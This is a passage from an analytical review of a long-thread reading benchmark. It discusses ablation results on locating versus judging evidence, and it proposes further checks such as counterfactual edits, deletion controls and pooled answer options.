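On this estimate, the average model gets about a third of the available benefit from the whole thread. But the share would be 0.42 if the question-only score on the full benchmark were 36%, and 0.26 if it were 40%. The average also doesn't show how the 18 models differ.

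The 55.0% is also a doubtful ceiling. In that condition, the model received the author's record of where the evidence was, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the rest of the thread was removed. If it wasn't, the model might score higher when given only the evidence. A score of 65%, for example, would lower the share to 0.22.

### Finding the comments or judging them?

Telling the models where to look raised the average score by 11.1 points, with similar gains for strong and weak models. When the models had to predict the relevant part themselves, the gain was only 1.0 point. Finding the evidence is therefore difficult, but even when told where it was, the models got 45% of the questions wrong on average.

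Liu and colleagues examined the remaining errors with Claude Opus 4.7 on 510 questions about 30 discussions. They gave the model two kinds of help, separately and together. One was the location of the evidence, which for the billboard question would be the ten direct replies. The other was a label for each comment under the question's rule, such as "endorses" or "pushes back".

| Help given to Claude Opus 4.7 | Score |
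|---|---|
| None, with step-by-step reasoning | 63.1% |
| Location of the evidence | 66.7% |
| Labels for the comments | 81.4% |
| Location and labels | 98.6% |

Giving the model the location raised its score by 3.6 points without the labels and 17.2 points with them. Giving it the labels raised its score by 18.3 points without the location and 31.9 with it. Either way, this model gained more from the labels, which helped it judge comments, than from the location, which helped it find them. The 3.6-point gain is 18 questions and could be chance. If the location changed whether the answer was right on 20% of the questions, the 95% interval would run from about −0.3 to 7.5 points.

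With both kinds of help, answering the billboard question only requires counting five, three and two. The score of 98.6% therefore shows that the right options follow from the authors' labels and that the model can add them up, but it shows little about how well the model reads. Liu and colleagues also had the model list the comments, label them and combine the labels by itself, which raised its score to 70.0%. They examined 50 of the errors it made with the location supplied and attributed 60% to misapplying the question's rule and 16% to misreading the structure of the thread.

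Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. Whether a joke endorses the billboard is partly a matter of opinion, and the model gets the author's opinion from the labels. The human results also suggest this. Trained contributors agreed with the author on 91% of the candidate questions, while five graduate students new to the benchmark averaged 72.4% (range 70.0% to 74.7%). The students may have read less carefully, but they also had less experience with how authors apply their rules. Giving a model the author's written rule without the labels would help show whether its errors come from not knowing the rule or from failing to apply it.

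### Checks to add

The easiest improvement would be to run every condition on all 1,462 questions and publish every model's answer to each question. The no-thread version should include the options and require a choice, and refusals should also be counted separately. Another version should contain only the marked comments and the comments they reply to. These scores would give a proper recovered share for each model and question type. A gain of 6 points for one model would still be barely distinguishable from zero, because there are about 16 questions per thread. If adding the thread changed whether the model was right on 40% of the questions, with a correlation of 0.1 within threads, the 95% interval would extend about 5 points either way.

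Counterfactual edits are the most important missing check. The billboard question suits them well. If a designer rewrites one supporter's reply pledging $25 as a refusal, the split changes from 5–3–2 to 4–4–2, which is already one of the options. A model that reads the replies should switch to that option. The designer should choose a reply that nobody answers or quotes, so that the rest of the thread still makes sense.

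The thread also needs a version whose edit leaves the answer unchanged, such as a pledge of $40 instead of $25. Without it, a changed answer might only mean that the model reacted to odd wording in the rewritten comment. Edited text can be easy to detect. In *ChainCheck*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) broke the connection between two passages by replacing a name in one of them. A program that measured only how probable each passage looked to a language model, without following the connection, could tell the original from the broken version in 99.7% of 2,214 pairs. Their neutral version kept the connection by replacing the name in both passages, so it changed more text than the broken version did. On LongSocialBench, both edits could change the same comment by the same amount.

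Models could draft the edits. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) used a program in which a model altered research papers, taking about two minutes per paper. Annotators then checked whether each change affected the argument, was plausible and was small. The annotators disagreed on 40% of the edits to conclusions. They might disagree as often about edits to jokes and sarcasm, so it would be best to start with questions that count clear actions.

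For questions that ask the model to pick out one reply, a designer could delete that reply and, as a control, delete an irrelevant one of the same length. If, with the relevant reply gone, models still choose the option about owners whose results have held up, they don't need the thread to answer. Counting how often models say that the evidence is missing would not be enough. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) deleted single examples from 53 language puzzles, where possible choosing ones that contained a word needed for at least one question. Three leading models were told to say so if they lacked information, but they rarely did, and they often answered correctly anyway. Some could have worked out the missing word from related forms. Deleting a comment from a discussion would pose the same problem if later replies reveal what it said.

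A further check would pool the options from several questions, making it harder for models to answer by ruling out weak ones. Eltahir and colleagues combine the options of several questions about one text into a single list, and the model assigns one option to each question. With five questions and 20 options, a random guess at one question is right 5% of the time instead of 25%. On QuALITY, a test with long passages, pooling lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 70% to 47% but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 96% to 92%. LongSocialBench has enough questions per thread to pool options this way, though designers would have to put questions that share options, such as "four comments", in separate pools. The benchmark would still need a no-thread baseline, because on both QuALITY and RACE, removing the passage reduced models' accuracy by a slightly smaller proportion with pooled options than with ordinary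 ones.
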